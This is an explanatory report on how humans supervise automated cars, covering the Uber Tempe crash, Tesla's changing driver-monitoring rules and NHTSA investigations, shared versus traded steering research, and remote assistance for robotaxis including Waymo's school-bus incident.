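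Uber had made it easier for an operator to stop watching the road, and less likely that anyone would notice. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to record what the system did. Uber then gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, who had a tablet to simplify the recording but sometimes had to look away from the road to use it. The change let Uber put more test cars on the road, but it removed a second person who could help watch the road and would have noticed a colleague watching television.

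Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, sacked nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It said that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively and lacking measures against complacency, and it traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

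Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and in March 2019 a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, Fortune (2019) reported. Vasquez was the only one of these parties whom prosecutors charged, and the charge was negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that a crash was not a question "of if but when" because Uber had left her without a second employee.

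Both descriptions seem fair. Vasquez could have prevented the crash by doing what Uber paid her to do. But Uber had already caught 18 other operators using phones, and it still left a single operator to make up for a car that wouldn't brake hard in the most urgent situations.

### Better monitoring

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car again. A new camera system alerted operators who looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. These are sensible changes, and the cameras would probably have detected Vasquez's behaviour long before the crash.

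Private drivers can get the alerts, but they have no colleague in the next seat and no employer who can sack them. The study of new Autopilot users suggests that some will learn how little they can do without setting off the monitor. The NTSB wants stricter monitors, which would make drivers do more, but a driver can keep their eyes on the road without thinking about what they see. Bainbridge saw the same weakness in making operators write down readings.

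### Sharing the steering

Another approach is to give the driver something to do, which some Level 2 systems already allow to a limited extent. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* explains that Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, whereas General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop centring the car. Mueller surveyed 1,260 owners of the four makes and found "sizable differences" between them. She said one plausible explanation was that people are less willing to step in if they have to keep switching the system back on.

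Users of Super Cruise and Autopilot were also the most comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. That fits her explanation, but the systems and their owners differ in many other ways. The San Antonio driver had a system that stays on while the driver steers, and still didn't watch the road.

An experiment can separate the steering design from the make of car. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. They compared two designs:

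- In shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel all the time, and the driver can feel what the automation is trying to do.
- In traded control, the automation steers until the driver applies enough force, then gives way completely. It starts to take over again once the driver has relaxed for more than a second.

Participants drove along a two-lane rural road at a fixed 50 km/h (31 mph), overtaking slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. They could steer but not brake. Each person did four runs with each design, and in every run the automation silently steered towards a motorcyclist.

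People reacted sooner with shared control than with traded control, by 1.33 standard deviations, a large difference. Drivers also had to steer less forcefully with shared control, and their shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist was longer, though only by about a third of a standard deviation. The two kinds of control showed no clear difference in how smoothly the car moved or how much the driver and automation worked against each other.

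The reaction-time result probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers measured reactions differently in the two designs. With shared control, they counted a response when the driver's force on the wheel began to oppose the automation's. A driver holding the wheel straight might do this as soon as the car started to swerve, before noticing the motorcyclist. The difference in time to collision is better evidence because it measures how close the car came to a crash, but it's small.

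The study also couldn't test complacency. The researchers had warned participants that the automation might cause collisions, and it failed in every run, each lasting less than two minutes, whereas a real driver might go months without a failure. The participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from a university, and George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary.

Shared control also has a drawback for drivers, who buy these systems partly to do less. Some participants disliked feeling the wheel push against them, and one felt less responsible when the automation seemed to force a move. People who reacted later tended to report a greater sense of control. The researchers suggest that a late, large correction may make drivers feel more in charge than a small, early one. If so, drivers' sense of control is a poor guide to how safely they are supervising.

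### Training

Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators would get so little practice. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, she argued that training should teach general ways of solving problems rather than responses to particular faults.

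Drivers can easily follow the first suggestion by switching the system off now and then. Training could also correct some of the beliefs reported in Mueller's survey. This could help because someone who thinks the car drives itself has no reason to watch it.

But training didn't prevent the Tempe crash. Uber's course taught operators to look for people crossing away from crosswalks and used motorised dummies as pedestrians on a closed track. Vasquez knew what to do if she saw a pedestrian, but the training didn't help while she was looking at something else. Uber later added lessons on distraction, but it also brought back the second operator.

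Bainbridge didn't think a human operator was a suitable safeguard against failures that develop within a few seconds. She argued that a plant where these can happen needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. After the Tempe crash, Uber stopped suppressing emergency braking and let the car brake hard even when braking couldn't prevent a collision. It also changed its radar frequencies and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands took priority, so that the factory emergency braking could stay on. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, the car no longer had to wait for the operator to brake.

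## How has Tesla changed what it asks of drivers?

Uber paid its supervisors, but Tesla relies mostly on its customers, and it has changed several times how its cars check on them.

Tesla has two Level 2 systems on the road. Autopilot combines cruise control with lane centring. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also makes turns, responds to traffic lights and follows a route.

### Hands on the wheel

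When Autopilot arrived in October 2015, its only check on the driver was a torque sensor in the steering. Tesla set how long a driver could go without applying force before a warning appeared, and drivers couldn't change this limit.

On 7 May 2016, a Model S on Autopilot was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned across the highway. The car hit the trailer, and the crash killed the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. The NTSB found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of his trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. That September, Tesla made Autopilot's warnings to hold the wheel come sooner. Drivers who ignored several warnings could not use Autopilot again until they parked. NHTSA closed its own investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect.

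More frequent warnings didn't help the sensor detect phone use. On 23 March 2018, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and into a damaged crash cushion at about 71 mph. The driver, Walter Huang, died. The NTSB blamed the steering error and Huang's distraction, probably by a game on his phone, and said Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver had contributed. Tesla settled with his family in April 2024.

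### The cabin camera

In May 2021, Tesla began using a camera above the rear-view mirror, alongside the torque sensor, to watch for inattentive drivers. According to Teslarati, a Tesla news site, the camera could apparently detect phone use, which the torque sensor couldn't. Not Tesla App's *Tesla adds Driver Monitoring System, DMS to Model 3 and Model Y* reported that the camera at first seemed to trigger alerts only when drivers were on their phones and not looking at the road. Tesla decided what counted as inattention, but owners could choose whether camera data left the car.

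NHTSA opened a new investigation of Autopilot that August because of a series of crashes at emergency scenes. The investigation led to a recall more than two years later.

### Rolling stops and Mad Max

NHTSA acted much faster against a feature of FSD. In October 2021, Tesla gave the test version three driving profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive, which the driver could choose from a menu. In Average and Assertive, the car could roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla limited this to all-way stops on roads with speed limits of 30 mph or less, when the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

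Tesla had let drivers select a setting that made the car roll through stop signs, which is a traffic violation. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, it recalled 53,822 cars and removed the feature with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said there had been no safety issue because the cars slowed to about 2 mph and continued only when the way was clear. Many human drivers do the same, but the feature relied on the cameras detecting every pedestrian, and a full stop gives both the driver and the software more time to notice someone they have missed.

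In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the test version of its Full Self-Driving software, partly because they could go through stop signs without fully stopping, even without the rolling-stop setting.

FSD version 14, released in October 2025, has speed profiles such as Sloth, Hurry and Mad Max, which affect how fast the car drives and how often it changes lanes. NHTSA contacted Tesla about Mad Max that month and said the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

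None of these profiles is meant to let the car skip a stop sign, but drivers have reported that the faster ones exceed speed limits. Ford's cruise control can do that too, but only at a speed the driver has set. When a driver selects Mad Max, the software chooses the speed to suit that driving style. Some drivers seem to think this means they aren't responsible for the speed. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving'* describes a driver in Colorado who blamed the system after being caught speeding.

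### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

By the time NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 reported crashes. It set aside about half, mostly because data were missing, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). The other 467 fell into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
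|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering | 111 | 0 |

These figures leave out 75 crashes that involved the test version of FSD, one of them fatal.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

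| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged.

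The crashes show that drivers could pass the monitor's checks without watching the road. A sample of crashes can't be used to measure how often Autopilot's users stop watching, though, because it leaves out every driver who looked up and braked in time.

NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that did a lot and was easy to switch on. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. Rivals generally used words like "assist" in their names.

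On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all of those it had sold in the United States. Its filing conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with five parts:

- Larger attention warnings, placed higher on the screen of the Model 3 and Model Y.
- Closer monitoring just after the driver switched Autopilot on.
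- Stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
- A one-week suspension for drivers whom Autopilot had forcibly shut out three or five times, depending on whether a cabin camera was available.
- An option to switch on Autopilot with one pull of the control stalk instead of two.

### The part that drivers could switch off

The last item addressed the 111 crashes where drivers had accidentally switched off automatic steering. With the two-pull method, cruise control and automatic steering were separate. A driver who nudged the wheel too hard could cancel the automatic steering while cruise control held the car's speed, and might not notice. In a detailed review of 55 such crashes, NHTSA found that 43 happened within five seconds of the override. With the single-pull method, the same nudge cancels both functions, so the car slows noticeably and the driver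 is more likely to realise that they have to steer.

Tesla left this option off by default in the recalled cars, so owners had to find it in a menu, and those who didn't know about the problem had little reason to look. NHTSA's testers found that they could change the setting even while driving.

NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether a recall has worked, on the day it closed the original case. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists among its concerns that the setting was opt-in and that drivers could easily reverse it. NHTSA also wanted to know why the recall didn't include other updates Tesla had released to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes.

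NHTSA's letter to Tesla the following month, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), describes two more problems. When testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, so a driver could undo that part of the remedy by covering the camera. Tesla had also already adjusted how sensitive the new monitoring was in the moments after a driver switched Autopilot on.

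NHTSA had by then identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip, and five followed an accidental steering override. It isn't possible to tell whether the recall reduced the crash rate without knowing how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage with and without the update, which should allow a fairer comparison.

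### Fewer reminders

Musk had been promising to relax the reminders before the recall. Around the start of 2023, he agreed with a suggestion that drivers with over 10,000 miles on FSD shouldn't get alerts about holding the wheel, and said an update was coming. NHTSA looked into the plan (Bishop, 2023, *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*). Given the evidence on complacency, a driver's experience is a doubtful reason for fewer reminders.

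In 2024 Tesla relaxed FSD's reminders for everyone, replacing most prompts to touch the wheel with camera monitoring. Sunglasses set off attention warnings at first. An update that September fixed this, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD attention monitoring system also checks for handheld devices*. The article also describes checks for objects in the driver's hands.

Tesla was slower to change its written instructions. In April 2025, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page in the US Model S manual, still told drivers to keep their hands on the steering wheel. By May 2026, Tesla had changed that sentence to say drivers must remain attentive and ready to take over at all times.

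No federal rule required Tesla to get approval for any of these changes. NHTSA responded to the risks of FSD mostly by investigating how the cars drove.

### What FSD requires now

The Dutch edition of Tesla's Model 3 manual describes hands-free operation in more detail on its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page. Drivers must keep their eyes on the road and their hands free to take over. If the camera can't see the driver's hands and arms clearly, the driver must again apply force to the wheel. A driver who ignores repeated warnings loses FSD for the rest of the trip, and if they still don't steer, the car turns on its hazard lights and stops.

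The manual forbids using handheld devices with FSD on. In December 2025, however, Musk said that the latest version would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. The manual makes no such exception, and texting while driving is illegal in most American states.

The Dutch manual also shows how control is divided:

| Item | Who controls it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring while FSD drives | Tesla | Always on |
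| Tutorial and quiz | Tesla | Required before first use |
| Suspension | Tesla | One week after five "strikeouts" |
| Maximum speed | Driver | A chosen percentage above the limit, or adjusted by the software to suit the scene |
| Lane changes | Software | No confirmation needed; the driver can request or cancel one |
| Pressing the brake to confirm a start from park | Driver | On or off |

A strikeout happens when the car shuts off FSD for the rest of a trip because the driver ignored several warnings. Tesla forgives each strikeout after three and a half days if the driver doesn't get another in that time. A driver who got one every four days would therefore get about 90 a year without being suspended.

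A separate warning alerts distracted drivers when FSD isn't driving. Drivers can turn this one off, but only for the current drive, according to Tesla's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning*.

In September 2026, Tesla began releasing FSD version 14.3.9, which can take over from someone driving manually. It may do this if a crash is imminent and braking alone might not prevent it, if the driver is seriously distracted, or if FSD has switched off unexpectedly. *特斯拉推送FSD v14.3.9监督版* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the software can steer and accelerate as well as brake. This could help in crashes where a driver accidentally cancels the automated steering. But Tesla hasn't said how often it expects FSD to intervene or how it will deal with false alarms, and the driver is still responsible for the car.

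### Two drivers who pressed the accelerator

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that McGee was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026). The judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn it, or at least to limit the punitive damages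 to three times the compensation, which would cut the total to about $172 million.

Tesla has settled most of the other cases before trial. In September 2026, it settled one about a Model S that hit a fire truck in California in 2023, killing the driver. The judge in that case had ruled that the name "Autopilot" was misleading, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Since the terms are confidential, the settlement gives little evidence of who was at fault.

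A more recent crash also involved the accelerator. On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver said a driver-assistance system was on. Tesla's head of self-driving replied that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and reached 73 mph (The Straits Times, *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home*, 2026). In July, the NTSB confirmed that the driver had overridden the system (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026).

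Both accounts can be true. According to Tesla's manual, drivers can press the accelerator while FSD is on, but the car may then fail to brake for obstacles. The crash is therefore not evidence that FSD would drive into a house on its own. The override doesn't explain why the driver pressed the pedal, though. He may have mistaken it for the brake, as drivers also do in cars with no automation.

The word "engaged" in other crash reports needs similar care. In its 2024 letter, NHTSA counted any crash where Autopilot had been on at some point in the previous 30 seconds, so a system can be "engaged" in a report even though the driver had taken over before impact. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a New Jersey crash that killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal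 crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases in November. Redactions in the federal records make it difficult for outsiders to tell what the software did.

### The open investigations

NHTSA has two large open investigations of FSD. One began in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, and initially covered about 2.4 million cars. In March 2026 the agency escalated that investigation and expanded it to 3.2 million cars, because the agency was concerned that FSD might not detect poor visibility or warn the driver about it.

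The other investigation began in October 2025 and covers traffic violations by about 2.9 million cars, such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. 新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, says NHTSA started with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle.

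NHTSA is asking whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). Even an attentive driver may have little time. Suppose a car is approaching a red light at 40 mph and would normally begin braking gently about 215 feet before the line. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 175 feet to stop. That leaves 40 feet, or about two-thirds of a second, to notice that the car hasn't begun to slow. The driver could brake earlier, but would then be braking for almost every red light.

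On 10 September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transportation secretary about 43 videos, collected by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. Seventeen were from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards against drivers who block the camera or wear sunglasses or hats to confuse it.

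Forty-three videos can't show how common this is, and some could be staged. A short clip also doesn't show whether the car stopped a minute later. But if even a few are genuine, the camera can fail to respond to a sleeping driver for long enough that someone in another car can film it.

### Tesla's case and its numbers

Tesla can point out that it tells drivers clearly what to do. In its 2026 release notes, reproduced by Teslascope, it says that FSD "does not make your vehicle autonomous" and warns drivers against complacency. The car's alerts repeat the message. The Katy crash also shows that early reports can wrongly blame the software.

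Tesla's advertising gives a different impression. In July 2026 the company posted a video of a 93-year-old woman using FSD to visit her family and run errands, and Musk has said FSD makes travel safer for older people. Brian White, an injury lawyer, told Osmonbekov that the people who would benefit most are "often the ones least able to supervise" it, because slow reactions and poor eyesight also make it harder to catch the software's mistakes. That seems right for some older drivers, though an alert 80-year-old who tires easily might benefit a lot.

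Tesla also cites its safety record, and its executives have said that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters found that this figure compares Tesla crashes severe enough to set off airbags with all American crashes, including minor ones, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*.

According to NHTSA, airbags go off in 18% of crashes reported to the police. If a car crashed as often as average, counting only its airbag crashes would therefore make it look 5.6 times safer than average. Correcting for this would reduce Tesla's figure from 10 to about 1.8. The correction is rough because Tesla also counts crashes that set off other devices, such as seat-belt tensioners. Tesla also misses some severe crashes when a car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna, which makes its record look better.

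The American average also includes many older cars. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a comparison with manually driven Teslas, in which the advantage shrinks to 1.7 times. The remaining advantage could be a real benefit, or it could reflect easier trips, since drivers choose when to use FSD and can take over when traffic gets difficult. A trial in which FSD was made available at random times would separate these explanations much better than another comparison of averages.

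Tesla has used its figures abroad too. After the Dutch regulator approved FSD, a Tesla manager told Swedish officials that it could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. Those numbers were based on American data and on the assumption that every vehicle was replaced by a Tesla using FSD. Sweden's transport agency said it would "look behind headline figures". In the United States, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal have asked NHTSA whether it has checked the claims or requested the crash data behind them.

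### Robotaxis without monitors

In January 2026, Musk announced that Tesla was removing the safety monitors from the passenger seats of its Austin robotaxis, but removing them across the fleet took months. By August, a website that tracks the cars had found signs that all of them were running without a monitor, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026).

On 22 July, Tesla said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Six weeks later the total had reached a million, according to Dow (2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*).

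The Austin fleet's earlier record was worse, with 14 crashes in its first 800,000 miles, mostly with monitors still on board. This is a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles, about eight times the American average in NHTSA's data. The comparison is probably unfair to Tesla, because robotaxi companies have to report many minor crashes that ordinary drivers don't.

The July figure doesn't prove much either. If the average American driver has a recorded crash about every 456,000 miles, as the comparison implies, that driver would have about a 43% chance of covering 380,000 miles without one. The result also depends on what Tesla considers "notable".

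On 3 September, Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards, some of which Tesla may have treated as not applying to the Cybercab (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla's remote workers can drive a robotaxi at up to 10 mph, but a passenger in a Cybercab can't brake or steer.

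In October, NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, including the Cybercab, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, and the agency has not decided whether to investigate further. An FSD owner could press the brake if the car sped past a school, but a Cybercab relies on its software to get the speed right.

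## How do people supervise cars that have no driver?

Cars with no driver get help from remote workers, usually after asking for it.

### From question to answer

Aurora's driverless trucks ask for help with things like unusual road closures, as Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. His letter was one of seven that companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. The details vary between companies, but a typical request goes like this:

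1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as a blocked pick-up area. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl before asking. Waymo's cars may ask even when they could confidently carry on.
2. The car sends a question with a live view of its surroundings, and sometimes a plan of its own. Zoox's staff can also see what the car intends to do next.
3. Software assigns the request to a free worker. At Waymo, the worker must have passed a test for that type of request.
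4. The worker answers the question, approves the car's plan or suggests another one, such as changing lanes twice to get around a jam.
5. The car compares the answer with what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.

Waymo's letter gives an example of the last step. A worker had suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to ride into it.

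Waymo says the average request takes seconds, and the car usually resolves the issue itself before the worker replies. If nobody replies to an Aurora truck, it should do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. When Motional's staff can't solve a problem remotely, the car stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send someone to it.

This is very different from constant monitoring. Tesla's remote workers watch a queue of requests and can't connect to a car whenever they like. Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet, but they get involved in the driving only when a car sends a request.

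Answering requests is less monotonous than watching a car, but someone who approves good plans all day may still become complacent. Waymo and Motional both measure how quickly their staff deal with requests, which could make complacency worse. But Waymo also measures whether the answers are correct, and takes people off live work when they make mistakes.

### Driving from a desk

Tesla lets its remote staff do more than give advice. They can change a robotaxi's path, move it a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph. They can take control only when the car is stationary or almost stationary and its software grants them access. Shi and colleagues call this kind of arrangement "event-based remote driving", in which a person drives for part of a trip and then returns control to the car.

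Waymo says it has never used remote driving. However, if a car has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained worker can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. This is close to remote driving, but as of February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training.

Aurora and May Mobility don't let remote staff control the steering or brakes. Aurora points out that this also stops a hacker from driving its trucks remotely. But if a vehicle can't move itself, someone has to go and get it. Tesla lets its remote staff move a badly placed car, and says it does so to avoid waiting for a police officer or a field worker.

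The low speed limit makes remote driving much safer. During a 300-millisecond delay, a car travels about 4 feet at 10 mph, compared with about 29 feet at 65 mph. The remote driver's reaction time adds to both distances.

### What the company decides and what the rider can do

The company running the fleet decides how many remote workers are on duty, where they work and which requests they may answer. It also sets their shifts and breaks, which affect how tired they are likely to get. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Zoox tracks its staff's workload and can reduce the number of robotaxis available if it gets too high.

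Some limits are hard-coded, such as Tesla's 10 mph maximum for remote driving.

A Tesla rider can ask for help and talk to a remote worker, but none of the companies describes a way for riders to choose closer supervision, such as paying for a person to watch the whole trip.

### The Senate inquiry

Senator Edward J. Markey sent each company 14 questions on 3 February 2026. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of the company's remote staff worked in the Philippines. Markey's office published its findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

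All seven companies refused to disclose how often people help their cars. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that a raw count would be a poor measure of the system, because the cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. It also said requests per mile had fallen over time. May Mobility said companies count sessions differently, so their figures could be misleading. Nuro cited security and privacy as well as commercial secrecy.

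May Mobility's objection is reasonable, but the companies could fix the problem by agreeing on a definition. Waymo could also publish both the total number of requests and the number where a worker's answer changed what the car did. The second number would be especially useful because it would show how often the car needed a person's judgement.

Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that its cars have become much better at getting around obstacles. But these figures are shares of the total, so they don't show whether people help the cars less often overall.

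Waymo's staffing gives a very rough upper limit on how often its cars get help. In February, about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. If each answer took 30 seconds and nobody paused, they could give about 1.4 million answers a week, or one for every three miles the cars drove. The real number is probably much lower, but the staffing figures can't show whether a car gets help every ten miles or every thousand.

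The companies were more open about latency, the time that information takes to travel between the car and the worker. These are the figures that Senator Markey's office published:

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 milliseconds | Not published |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 milliseconds | Not published |
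| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not published |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back to it | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

The report warns that even a millisecond of delay can matter when a car needs guidance in a dangerous situation. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established a delay limit for remote assistance.

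The companies reply that their cars don't wait for a person before avoiding a collision. Zoox says that if a worker is looking at old images, the car won't follow advice that conflicts with what is there. This makes latency less important for advice than for driving. The extra tenth of a second it takes to reach Waymo's staff abroad is also small compared with the seconds a worker needs to look at the scene and respond. Tesla's silence is harder to defend, because its staff can drive the cars.

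Markey also criticised Waymo for using workers without American driving licences. About half of its remote staff are in the Philippines and hold local licences. Waymo says it trains them on American road rules and leaves the most complex tasks, such as dealing with collisions, to staff in the United States. A licence exam is fairly undemanding, so good training could replace it, but outsiders can't easily check the training's quality, though Waymo had the testing company TÜV SÜD audit its programme in 2025.

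California and Germany have their own rules for remote staff, but the United States has no federal standard. Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was working on a bill covering latency, reporting, and the location and qualifications of remote staff, according to a 2026 press release from his office.

### The school bus in Austin

Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. His report cited a recent case where that hadn't happened.

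At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a clear, dry morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side of a bus. The street had two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no physical divider. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals.

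An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past on the Waymo's side of the road before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it, and nobody was hurt.

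The NTSB gave no reason for the worker's mistake in its preliminary report of 3 March and has not yet published a probable cause. The worker may have had a poor view, misread the question or answered too quickly. The worker was in the United States, so Waymo's use of overseas staff doesn't explain the mistake. Latency is also an unlikely explanation, because the bus had been showing its signals since before the Waymo stopped, and a delay of a fraction of a second wouldn't have hidden them.

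Waymo's cars can reject a suggested path if their sensors detect a cyclist in the way. In this case, the car requested help with a question its software couldn't answer confidently, so the software also couldn't recognise that "No" was wrong. The road ahead may also have been clear, in which case a check for collisions would have found no reason for the car to stay stopped.

A simple calculation shows why a car would usually trust the answer. Suppose the car thinks there is a 70% chance that the bus's signals are on, and remote workers answer this kind of question correctly 99.5% of the time. If a worker answers "No", the chance that the signals are on falls to about 1.2%. If the car had started out 99% sure that they were on, the chance after a "No" would still be about 33%.

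A 1.2% chance may still be too high. Waiting would delay the car by perhaps half a minute, while driving on could kill a child. Waymo could therefore require stronger evidence before a car passes a school bus than before it drives around a parked van. It might ask a second worker, or keep the car still until its sensors clearly show that the stop arms are in. A second worker would help less if both saw the same poor image.

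Most of the other drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped. Of the six vehicles that did, only the Waymo had first sent a question to a person. But people rely on a driverless car to drive better than an impatient commuter.

Waymo's earlier school bus violations had a different cause. In August 2025 it released software that changed how its cars predicted what other vehicles would do. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the software then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it or another priority vehicle, and those cars drove on to get out of the way. Waymo finished updating the software in November.

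The violations continued. Austin's school district has documented 19, including one where a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2,895 cars to find out whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it hadn't received a school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but police and bus cameras don't catch every violation. NHTSA still has to determine how many of the later cases came from the software and how many from bad advice.

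### When every car asks at once

Remote assistance can also fail when workers answer correctly but too slowly. During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, as programmed, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these confirmations in its early days as a precaution, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

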